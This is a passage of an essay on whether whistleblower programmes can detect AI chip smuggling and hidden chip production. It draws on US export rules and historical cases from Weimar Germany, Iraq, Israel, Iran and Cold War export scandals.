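# Whistleblower programmes as a way to detect hidden chip production and chip smuggling: the historical record

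## What insiders can reveal about hidden chips, and how success is measured

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built to train and run large artificial-intelligence models. The United States restricts their sale to China and some other countries through export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers without a licence. Some firms and brokers secretly break these laws. A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge of a violation who reports it to an authority, a journalist or the public. A whistleblower programme is a standing official scheme that invites such reports and offers money, protection or both. Insiders have exposed secret weapons work, illegal exports, securities fraud and pollution at sea, with very uneven results. How well whistleblowing would work against hidden chips depends on who can see them and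 how often that knowledge leads officials to act.

Insiders attract interest partly because monitoring from outside has limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI, which searched only for large facilities, had located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Covert compute, meaning AI chips held or used secretly in breach of a law or an agreement, typically consists of a few thousand chips in an ordinary building, which satellite images could miss.

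### Two kinds of violation

Most known cases involve smuggling finished chips. Officials call this diversion. The goods leave the maker with a declared buyer and destination, then move to a forbidden one. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two main routes. Shell companies in third countries buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. Larger operators set up a real cloud-computing company as a front, order directly from server builders or chip makers, and send part of the stock on to China. Chinese sellers told reporters that they labelled shipments as tea or toys. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found 50 diverted shipments that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in all.

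The other kind of violation happens earlier, at the fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A state or company could build a fab in secret or order chips from an existing one under a false name. A secret fab for frontier AI chips looks infeasible today because only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that barrier to last for the coming years but to weaken if dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power. Orders under a false name are a more immediate worry, and US officials have already investigated TSMC over chips it made for Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

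Supplying a secret fab in China with controlled equipment would break US export law, but the fab's existence alone would not. The fab itself would be a violation under the international limits on AI hardware that several research groups have proposed. One such draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on whistleblowers to reveal hidden stockpiles and black markets. It argues that states would sign only if fear of AI were widespread, and that this fear would also make some people willing to talk. This seems right for a country where the fear is real, but it is much less reassuring when a government signs in bad faith and picks its own staff.

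### What US law forbids in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most US export controls. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 45 countries. It also requires one to sell them anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

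Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have judged licence applications to ship Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips from the United States to China case by case, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. US chip makers have won approval to sell about 880,000 of the less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The chip model therefore matters to a would-be whistleblower, because a rack of H200s in Shenzhen may be lawful, while Nvidia's newer B200s almost certainly are not.

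BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extended the controls in three directions:

- Exporters now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting duties.
- Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, by a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeated.
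- Contract chip makers and packagers have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip. This tightened the customer checks in a rule of January 2025, and it bears directly on orders under a false name.

Congress may go further. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that in November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included a Chip Security Act to curb smuggling. The act was not yet law.

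### Who sees what

Few people see a whole scheme. Most see the part that crosses their desk.

| Insider | What the job can reveal | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and compliance staff at chip makers, server builders and resellers | The buyer's name and owners, the size of the order, implausible explanations | Where the servers go after delivery |
| Freight forwarders and warehouse workers | Changed destinations, new labels, routes that make no commercial sense | The exact chip model and the buyer's licence |
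| Data-centre technicians | Serial numbers, missing machines, the tenants who use the rest | Who owns the tenant, and where missing machines went |
| Fab and packaging engineers | The chip's design, its likely purpose, the number of wafers | The real client behind the order |
| Equipment and materials suppliers | Machines, spare parts and chemicals at a site that should not need them | What the site finally produces |

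The November rule gives compliance staff more of the evidence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including who owns those customers. A clerk who has to file those records will notice when they are missing.

Hidden production involves more specialised witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, cites an interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing. The interviewee said that many people in the company would by default know of a change to an existing chip's design, because the process involves several layers of sign-off and physical tests for anomalies. This is one person's account, and it concerns tampering with a known design. An order placed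 under a false name could pass through the same sign-offs with every engineer believing the client was genuine. Engineers at a secret fab would know a great deal, but the state would have vetted them first.

Large projects are easier to investigate because more people could report them. The same study counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 model and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit builders, maintenance crews and suppliers. But a violator can confine the secret to a small, closely watched group, and automation may shrink the workforce further. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. The sites that satellites are most likely to miss therefore also have the fewest insiders.

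### From knowledge to enforcement

An insider's knowledge leads to consequences for a violator only if six things happen. Someone must know the relevant facts, recognise them as a violation and report them. An official must then believe the report, investigators must confirm it, and a penalty or seizure must follow.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each step succeeds 70% of the time once the step before it has succeeded. Out of 100 violations, 70 have an insider who knows the facts, and in 49 that person recognises the offence. About 34 lead to a report, 24 to a report that officials believe, 17 to confirmation and 12 to a penalty. If a reward raised the reporting rate alone to 90%, the number of penalties would rise from 12 to 15. Raising belief and confirmation to 90% as well would bring it to 25. However, 70% is probably far too high for reporting. At 10%, with the other steps unchanged,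 fewer than two violations in 100 would end in a penalty. The early steps are more likely to succeed when there are several witnesses, though colleagues who fear the same employer may well all stay silent.

Insiders can find it hard to recognise a violation. For years BIS advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user; WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the guidance. BIS now maintains that its controls have covered such arrangements for Chinese companies since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many firms in the region, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable. A technician in Malaysia who installed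 servers for a Chinese tenant in 2025 would have had little reason to suspect an offence, and lawyers still disagree about whether there was one.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. A broker in Shenzhen therefore has no local authority to report such sales to and would have to inform a foreign government.

The later steps depend on investigators. According to CNAS, smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS has an enforcement budget of $55 million a year. A credible report can easily wait in a queue. Even when two governments look into a case, it may stall between suspicion and confirmation. The Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, since 2024 on suspicion that it diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen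 Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. US and Singaporean officials inspected its premises in 2025 and questioned an executive, but Singapore could not find enough evidence to charge her. Megaspeed says that it follows the law, and a US criminal investigation continues.

### Channels for a report

A paid programme promises the whistleblower a reward, often a share of the penalty. The usual American model is the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial fraud. CNAS wants a similar scheme for export violations, and a Senate bill of April 2025 would create one. The Justice Department's criminal division already has a pilot programme that takes reports of export violations from company insiders, according to *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, a National Law Review article that promotes a law firm's services to whistleblowers.

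People who report to unpaid tip lines have to do less, but they also get less in return. A tip is any report of a suspected violation, from an insider or an outsider, named or anonymous, so tip lines also receive reports from competitors and strangers. An anonymous tip, for example, started Singapore's 2025 server-fraud case.

In a qui tam suit, a private person sues the violator on the government's behalf and keeps a share of any money recovered. The US False Claims Act allows these suits over fraud that costs the government money, such as tariff evasion. CNAS has urged Congress to allow them for export violations too. A whistleblower who sues needs a lawyer and evidence good enough for a court, which is much more than a phone tip requires.

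People who leak to the press get no reward or official protection, yet much of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from journalists. CNAS counted six news outlets with independent evidence of the trade. But many of the outlets' sources were sellers describing or advertising their own business, so it isn't useful to count them as whistleblowers.

A defector is an insider who leaves a state programme and gives its secrets to another government, usually through an intelligence service that questions the person and may arrange a new life abroad. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats intelligence work separately from whistleblower programmes because spies do not need the suspected state's consent. A formal whistleblower programme works best with that consent, since staff would need regular private meetings with inspectors and a confidential look at what their employer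 had declared. The study describes the effectiveness of both methods as unclear. A defector's success is therefore weak evidence that a reward programme would work, and so is a reward programme's success against company fraud when the target is a state secret.

### Why the record is hard to read

The natural measure of success is the detection probability, the chance that a given violation is discovered within a stated time. Nobody can calculate it, because that would require knowing how many violations went undiscovered.

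Epoch AI's work on smuggling is the most careful attempt to get around this. Indictments and press investigations up to the end of 2025 pointed to diverted or missing chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The first figure is 45% of the second, but this percentage is not evidence of how often chip smuggling comes to light, because Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate to reach its estimate. The assumed rate draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and has a median of about 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, or to 60% in a footnote. The allegations are also mostly unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

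Measured success also depends on whether one counts cases or chips. Epoch AI lists twelve alleged diversion cases. By a simple sum, two of them, Megaspeed and a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power, while another involves a college student with six chips. An insider who exposed either of the two largest cases would add only one case to the total but a large number of chips.

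Trade statistics can help detect smuggling even when no whistleblower comes forward. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how customs agencies treat goods in transit may explain part of the gap. If smuggling explains most of it, about $3 billion of chips may have been smuggled through Malaysia alone.

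Studies of whistleblowing often report a different figure, the share of known cases that insiders brought to light. If that share were 40%, and authorities or journalists knew of a quarter of all violations, insiders would have exposed 10% of the total. Using Epoch AI's range of 10% to 80% for the share of violations that are known, the result would be between 4% and 32%.

Even in known cases, secrecy hides some tips that mattered, because agencies promise whistleblowers confidentiality and protect intelligence sources. An indictment may describe the smuggling in detail without explaining how the inquiry began. Any count of recent cases will also miss investigations already under way, because these can stay secret for a long time. In the Supermicro case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the main buyer long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

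A tip can also get too much credit. The agency may already suspect the company, in which case the violation might have come to light anyway. A tip's value depends on what would have happened without it, and the files needed to establish that are usually closed. Yet a report that only confirms an old suspicion can still make a prosecution possible. In an investigation like the one into Megaspeed, where officials had suspicions but Singapore lacked the evidence for a charge, an employee with shipping records could provide the evidence to charge the company or clear it. A count of violations discovered by whistleblowers would not include that contribution.

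## Hidden weapons production: Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991

Inspectors in Germany paid for tips about hidden weapons as early as the 1920s, when the German army was doing much of the hiding. In Iraq in the 1990s, the major disclosures came from defectors and import records. Both governments had been forced to admit foreign inspectors after losing a war, and no outside body has comparable access to chip factories or data centres today. Insiders in Germany and Iraq were therefore better placed to report than an engineer at a secret fab would be.

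### Paid informers in Germany

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles capped the German army at 100,000 men and dissolved its general staff. It also banned tanks, submarines, chemical weapons and military aircraft. Factories needed Allied approval to make the weapons that remained legal. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, made up of French, British, Italian, Belgian and Japanese officers, checked compliance until early 1927, and its inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), a study of how victors have disarmed defeated states, counts 33,381 inspections.

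Germany had disposed of many weapons before the inspectors arrived, so nobody had a reliable count of what should exist. The treaty also did not define war material, so officers had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles were weapons of war. Many Germans refused to cooperate, and in the autumn of 1924 crowds in Ingolstadt and Passau threw stones at Allied officers' cars.

The Commission tried to make up for this by paying informers. Tanner quotes a secret Commission report that allowed rewards of up to 2.5% of the value of what an informer exposed, capped at 10,000 marks and paid only if inspectors found the material. The money came from funds that the German government had to advance.

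Paying only for finds was sensible, because an invented tip earned nothing. The cap on rewards was a worse idea, because an informer reached it with a find worth 400,000 marks. Exposing a whole factory therefore earned no more than exposing a well-stocked warehouse. If the Commission never raised the cap, the inflation of 1922 and 1923 would have made even the maximum reward worthless.

It is hard to say how well the rewards worked. The Commission claimed that 20 million denunciations had given it nearly perfect information. Germany had roughly 60 million inhabitants, so this would mean one denunciation for every three people and about 600 for every inspection. The number is probably a misprint or a boast. The claim of near-perfect information is also doubtful, since the Commission had no way to know what it had missed. Inspectors certainly found hidden arms, including 600 gun barrels in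 one plant in Saxony, but without a count of the rewards paid, it is unclear how often an informer had sent them.

After the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr had interrupted most inspections for almost two years, the Allies ordered a general inspection. Over five months and more than 2,000 site visits, the inspectors found that Germany had complied with the disarmament terms in 95% of cases. That figure covers only the obligations they could check, so it does not show what Germany was making in places they did not inspect.

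The Allies did not always act even on good information. They withdrew the Commission in 1927 although they knew of violations. Its British member, Brigadier Morgan, described the withdrawal as a concession made for the Locarno Pact, the 1925 settlement that brought Germany back into European diplomacy. An informer who had risked prison in 1924 might have seen the Allies give up the whole inspection system less than three years later.

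### What it cost to talk

German law could treat exposing illegal weapons as treason, even though the treaty that banned the weapons was also binding on Germany. Prosecutors used two provisions, according to *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026). Section 92 of the criminal code covered releasing news that had to stay secret from other governments for the "good of the Reich". The Espionage Act of 1914 covered military secrets more broadly. Penalties ranged from six months of fortress confinement, which many political offenders regarded as honourable, to fifteen years in a *Zuchthaus*, a prison with harsh conditions.

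In December 1925 the supreme court convicted Walter Bullerjahn, who had worked at an arms factory in the Berlin suburb of Wittenau, of selling the factory's secrets to the Commission. The court heard the case behind closed doors and sentenced him to fifteen years. *High Treason* (1925), a cable from Berlin in New Zealand's Hawera Star, reported that his information had led to an inspection with serious political consequences.

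Bullerjahn's conviction relied heavily on a witness whose name the court kept secret. In 1928 it emerged that the witness was Baron von Gontard, a director of the company that had employed Bullerjahn. Gontard had told the prosecutor that British members of the Commission had named Bullerjahn as their source, but he had not seen Bullerjahn do anything himself. After a long public campaign, the supreme court acquitted Bullerjahn in 1932.

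If the acquittal was right, Bullerjahn was never an informer and can't count as a success for the reward scheme. His case would still have frightened his colleagues, because it showed that any employee with access to the stores could fall under suspicion after an inspection, whether or not he had talked. Gontard's story was damaging even if he made it up, because workers who heard it would have believed that Allied officers gossiped about their sources. The Commission offered informers at most 10,000 marks to take these risks.

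Journalists usually received lighter punishments. The best-known case began in March 1929, when the weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article accusing the German army of building an illegal air force and working with the Red Army. Walter Kreiser, who wrote it, was an aircraft designer who had been writing about aviation for years. In November 1931 the supreme court sentenced him and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison each. A New York newspaper remarked at the time that the judgment could hardly please the German Foreign Office, since it drew attention to matters that might otherwise have been forgotten. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served nearly eight months before an amnesty freed him, and he later received the Nobel Peace Prize.

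Tscheu argues that historians have exaggerated how harsh the courts were. Prosecutors had to open a file on every complaint, so a year with about 600 pending treason cases could end with four convictions. Over the life of the republic, the supreme court convicted only eleven journalists of this kind of treason, most of them communists. Their sentences averaged eighteen months of fortress confinement, and they could go on publishing from their cells. The Foreign Office often asked prosecutors to drop cases before trial. Berthold Jacob, convicted in 1928, had said beforehand that he and his supporters were not worried about prosecution. Tscheu concludes that the convictions generally had no lasting deterrent effect.

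This seems right for committed pacifist writers, but they are the people who published despite the risk. Court records would not show a machinist who saw gun barrels behind a false wall, thought of Bullerjahn and said nothing. Factory workers also answered to a foreman and lacked the editors, lawyers and allies in parliament that journalists had.

Whistleblowers risked murder as well as prison. Members of the "Black Reichswehr", an illegal reserve force, killed people they considered traitors. Whistleblowers also faced social pressure. Bergien (2008), in *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service*, points to wide support for the illegal preparations at national and local level. Few politicians fought the preparations, even on the left. Paul Levi, a Social Democrat who defended journalists in court, said in 1928 that nobody in his party's parliamentary group seriously opposed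 secret rearmament.

Press exposure also had a problem with accuracy. In internal records, the foreign and defence ministries described most of the pacifists' reports as partly wrong, exaggerated or invented. The ministries had an obvious motive to think so, but the writers probably did make many mistakes, because they worked from scraps of information and had no right to inspect anything.

### What stayed hidden

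Secret production in Germany went on throughout the Commission's time there. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a Columbia University study of how to police an arms treaty, describes some of the methods. Factories made weapons alongside ordinary goods. Builders put arms into hollow walls. Owners kept sending some crates from one railway station to another so that they didn't have to store them in a warehouse.

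Germany also did forbidden work in Soviet Russia, where the Commission had no right to go. Secret cooperation between the two countries began in 1921 and came to include training and the manufacture of banned weapons. The nearest modern equivalent is a Chinese company that runs its computing in a Malaysian data centre.

Another secret programme came to light in 1927 during the bankruptcy of Phoebus, a film company, after the Commission had left. Captain Walther Lohmann of the navy's transport division controlled secret funds and ran a string of research and development projects. According to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, the projects got out of control and became an acute embarrassment to the Defence Ministry. The government hushed the affair up, but the defence minister still lost his job over it.

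Melman compares Germany with British-ruled Palestine, where the Jewish underground army made and smuggled weapons for about twenty years. Its workshops each employed between a handful and more than a hundred people. One operated inside a tannery that smelled so bad that British officers would not go in. Melman reports that the British found no more than 1% of the illegal arms, and that the underground's leaders knew of no proven British agent in their ranks. Much of this probably comes from the people who fooled the British, so the 1% figure may be unreliable. Still, the British were experienced, well equipped and free to search house by house.

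Melman thinks secret production on this scale needs a core group with a cause worth personal risk, protection from a government or something like one, and enough skill to make the work look ordinary. Chip smugglers mostly lack such a cause. A freight forwarder who relabels servers does it for money, so a reward may be enough to persuade him to inform. A state that built a secret fab could have all three, and China could also use its secrecy law to deter informants.

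### Iraq: what the defectors revealed and what the accounts showed

After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took charge of nuclear inspections, and a new UN Special Commission handled the rest. Both had wide powers of access. Tanner notes that UN inspectors carried out the disarmament in Iraq themselves, whereas the German government had destroyed its own surplus weapons under the supervision of the Allied control commission.

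| Date | What came out | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 1991 | A large programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets | A defector's account, then inspectors' photographs |
| 1 July 1995 | Production of biological warfare agents | Accounting for imported growth media |
| 17 August 1995 | Bombs and missile warheads filled with those agents, and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb | Hussein Kamel's flight to Jordan on 8 August |
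| 20 August 1995 | Crates of weapons records at a farm | The same flight |

The 1991 defector told American officials that Iraq was enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation. This method sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms, which a bomb needs, curve slightly more than the heavier ones and land in a separate collector. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient, so analysts were mostly looking for other technologies. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the heavy equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted the programme in early July.

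This case is close to the best that can be expected from an insider's report, because the defector told investigators what kind of machine to look for and the machines were too big to hide quickly. Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than twenty years, and IAEA inspectors had regularly visited its main nuclear centre without learning of the programme.

In the biological case, suppliers' records helped expose Iraq's programme. Bacteria are grown in nutrient mixtures called growth media, which hospitals use in small amounts to diagnose infections. The records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media in the late 1980s, while its hospitals needed well under a tonne a year. Much of it had arrived in large drums, which are better suited to industrial production than to hospital use. Iraqi officials offered various explanations, but inspectors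 could not establish where about 17 tonnes had gone. In April 1995 the Special Commission told the Security Council that Iraq had failed to account for it. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons.

Hussein Kamel fled five weeks later. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programmes, so the government had to assume that he would tell everything, and it decided to speak first. Officials admitted that they had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 they had begun a crash programme to make a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. They blamed Kamel for the concealment and led inspectors to some 150 boxes of records at his farm. Iraq disclosed most of this before the UN interviewed Kamel.

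In August 2002 US Vice-President Dick Cheney used Kamel's story to argue that defectors had often taught the West more than inspections had. The dates don't really support him on biological weapons. Kamel's flight revealed how far the programme had gone, but inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit production, using little more than invoices and arithmetic. Their pressure may also have left the government with fewer lies it could still tell when he defected.

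Kamel told UN officials on 22 August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the Gulf War. This claim received much less attention than his defection. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 under a promise of pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

The same kind of accounting is possible with chips. Nvidia's delivery records are the equivalent of the growth-media invoices, and a data centre that can't show inspectors the machines it bought has to account for them, as Iraq did for its growth media. An insider helps most once a shortfall has been found, by showing where the missing goods went.

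### Curveball

"Curveball" was the codename of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed about 100 reports from him to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but did not let the Americans question him properly, so US analysts had to judge his credibility when almost none of them had met him.

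The events of 1995 helped make his account plausible. Iraq had made biological weapons and lied about them for years, and moving production onto trucks would have been a clever response to inspections. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. UN inspectors visited the site at the centre of Curveball's story that month and found no sign of the laboratories. The invasion began on 20 March.

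No laboratories were found afterwards. US intelligence withdrew his reports in 2004, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had made the story up. He admitted this to a British newspaper in 2011 and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. His claims were the main basis for the US government's belief in mobile biological laboratories, but the war can't be blamed on him alone, since the government had other reasons for invading and other bad intelligence.

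Three other sources had seemed to support him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had flagged one of them, a defector, as a fabricator in May 2002, but his claims stayed in circulation. Agreement between sources is weak evidence if nobody has checked each of them.

Asylum and a political aim gave Curveball enough reason to lie without a reward scheme, although critics of such schemes often worry that money attracts liars. Germany's earlier rule of paying only for material that inspectors found would not have made him honest, but it would have focused attention on whether anyone had found anything. His story about mobile laboratories was hard to disprove, because an empty site could be explained by saying that the trucks had left. Claims about a hidden data centre are easier to test, because the building stays in place and needs a lot of electricity.

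### Vanunu and Natanz

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. He secretly took dozens of photographs there and gave them to the *Sunday Times* of London, which published his story on 5 October 1986. Experts who studied the material concluded that Israel might have 100 or more nuclear weapons, well above most earlier estimates. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome, kidnapped him and taken him back to Israel. A court sentenced him to eighteen years for treason and espionage, and he spent more than eleven of them in solitary confinement.

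Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu exposed a secret weapons programme but not a treaty violation. His report was strong because he had photographs, so nobody could dismiss it as another exile's unsupported story. But the report led to no inspection, and Israel kept its weapons.

Inspections followed the disclosure of Natanz, but the source is still disputed. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It credited its own network inside Iran. Several journalists have since reported that Israeli intelligence found Natanz and gave the information to the exiles, and US officials have suggested that they already knew of the site. The group described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel, either mistaking its purpose or leaving it out.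 Outside analysts used satellite images that December to identify it as a uranium enrichment plant, and IAEA inspectors saw the centrifuges in February 2003.

The disclosure of Natanz is one of the most important insider reports on record if Iranian insiders told the exiles about the site, but it may not be an insider report at all if a spy agency used the exiles as a mouthpiece. There are so few cases of hidden weapons production that reclassifying this one would noticeably change any estimate of how often insiders expose them.

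### A treaty duty to report

Vanunu went to prison because his loyalty to the public conflicted with his duty to the state. In the 1950s, several American writers proposed to remove that conflict by treaty. Governments that agreed to disarm would also make it every citizen's legal duty to report violations to an international inspectorate. Melman called this "inspection by the people". RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) similarly proposed seeking evidence of violations from people who knew about them, to supplement physical searches.

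Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work in many different trades. A single defector could expose a project that large. Bansak (2012) revived the proposal half a century later and repeated this point.

Melman worked out some of the practical details:

- The inspectorate would get radio time and newspaper space to tell people what suspicious work looks like, such as parts with unusually fine tolerances.
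- People could report by ordinary post. Inspectors would constantly mail test letters to themselves from all over the country, and a missing or opened letter would alert them to interference.
- Anyone who reported would automatically receive protection, if necessary by moving to another country.

Many workers on a secret project don't know what they are making, as Melman acknowledges. His example is the Manhattan Project, which organised the production of the atomic bomb so that most people saw only their own piece. This weakens detection by whistleblowers, because a project can have far fewer useful witnesses than employees.

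To find out whether people would report, Melman's study commissioned a poll in six countries in March 1958. These are the percentages who answered yes:

| Country | Favour worldwide inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Great Britain | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 78 | 71 | 63 |
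| Japan | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Scientists and engineers were more willing to report than other respondents (84% against 69%), but there were only 51 of them across all six countries. The national samples were also uneven, with about 1,600 people in the United States and 1,000 in Britain but only 200 to 290 in each of the other four countries.

The results are surprisingly high, but William Evan, the sociologist who ran the poll, warned against reading them as predictions. Most respondents had never thought about the question before. Melman replied that even half the stated number would provide massive support.

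The wording is a bigger problem, I think it fair to say, than the sample.

Respondents were asked whether they would report "someone" in their country who was secretly making forbidden weapons, which they could easily have taken to mean a gang or a rogue company. Several Americans explained their answer by saying that citizens should obey the law, but this doesn't show what they would do if their own government or employer were breaking it. Melman thought that public backing on this scale could have frustrated Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s, but many Germans did oppose rearmament then, and the army continued anyway. Poll respondents also risked nothing by answering, whereas Bullerjahn's colleagues knew how they could be punished for reporting. The later estimates consider how far actual reporting rates fall short of stated willingness.

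The idea faded in the 1960s along with hopes for general disarmament. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project and spent decades campaigning against the bomb, revived it in *Societal Verification* (1993) for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. He argued that technical inspection might be good enough to police small arsenals but not a complete ban, because it could not guarantee that no warheads were hidden, and even a handful would give a cheating state enormous power. He thought citizens could help by reporting violations, provided that the treaty obliged every member to make reporting a duty under national law, so that it would no longer be treason.

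In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that an accused government should pay the informant a million dollars tax-free, returnable if the information proved false. Rotblat had doubts about paying informants, because he thought that reporting should come from moral conviction and that money might encourage false reports. He also feared that a government could flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it. As safeguards, he proposed investigating each informant's good faith, considering penalties for deliberate lies and ignoring anonymous reports. Ignoring anonymous reports looks like a mistake. The Singapore server-fraud case began with an anonymous tip, and in a dangerous country anonymity may be the only protection an informant trusts.

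His better idea was that scientists' professional bodies could keep registers of who worked where and notice when specialists changed jobs, stopped publishing or disappeared into a project with no clear purpose. Nobody inside the project would have to betray it. The same method could detect a group of chip engineers who left their employers in the same few months, although plenty of legitimate start-ups would look identical.

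Whistleblowing is difficult in closed states, because they can punish anyone who reports and probably the person's family too. Melman largely conceded this, writing that inspectors in the Soviet Union and its allies might have to rely almost entirely on their own monitoring, though he hoped their presence would gradually encourage people to speak.

Rotblat used Saddam Hussein's Iraq as a test case. He argued that if Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would take this as a sign that it wanted nuclear weapons and respond with sanctions and import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices in the country, which would make reporting easier. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

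The first half of this is reasonable, but the second half does not account for a government that signs a treaty and then violates it, as Iraq had done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a government could pass the required law, print the inspectorate's address in the newspapers and post a policeman across the street to watch who went in. The defector of 1991 and Hussein Kamel both fled before disclosing what they knew, rather than going to an office in Baghdad.

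This makes offering informants a safe way out of the country more valuable than imposing a legal duty to report. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had already proposed asylum for informants and their families in their plan for a disarmed world. The Security Council tried something similar in November 2002, when it gave inspectors the right to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews. The inspectors left Iraq four months later without taking anyone abroad. This is weak evidence about whether asylum works, since the scientists no longer had any stockpiles to reveal.

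## Toshiba Machine and ZTE: two illegal export schemes reported by insiders

In Germany and Iraq, the government an informer would normally have turned to was itself breaking the rules. Someone who knows about a company's illegal exports is usually better placed, because at least one government wants the information and can act on it. Two well-known cases involved such an informant. In 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a small Japanese trading firm, reported that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union machines for cutting ship propellers. In 2012 Ashley Yablon, a company lawyer in Texas, told the FBI that his employer, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE, was discussing how to hide its sales of American equipment to Iran. Both men were right about the main facts, but the first penalty in each case came long afterwards, 17 months after Kumagai's letter and almost four years after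 Yablon's interview.

### What the Soviet Union bought

During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in Paris in January 1950, and its members were Japan and almost all the NATO countries. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement. No treaty bound the members, they kept the lists of forbidden goods secret, and every decision had to be unanimous. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen and left enforcement to each country's customs officers and police, so it could do little with a report of a violation except pass it on.

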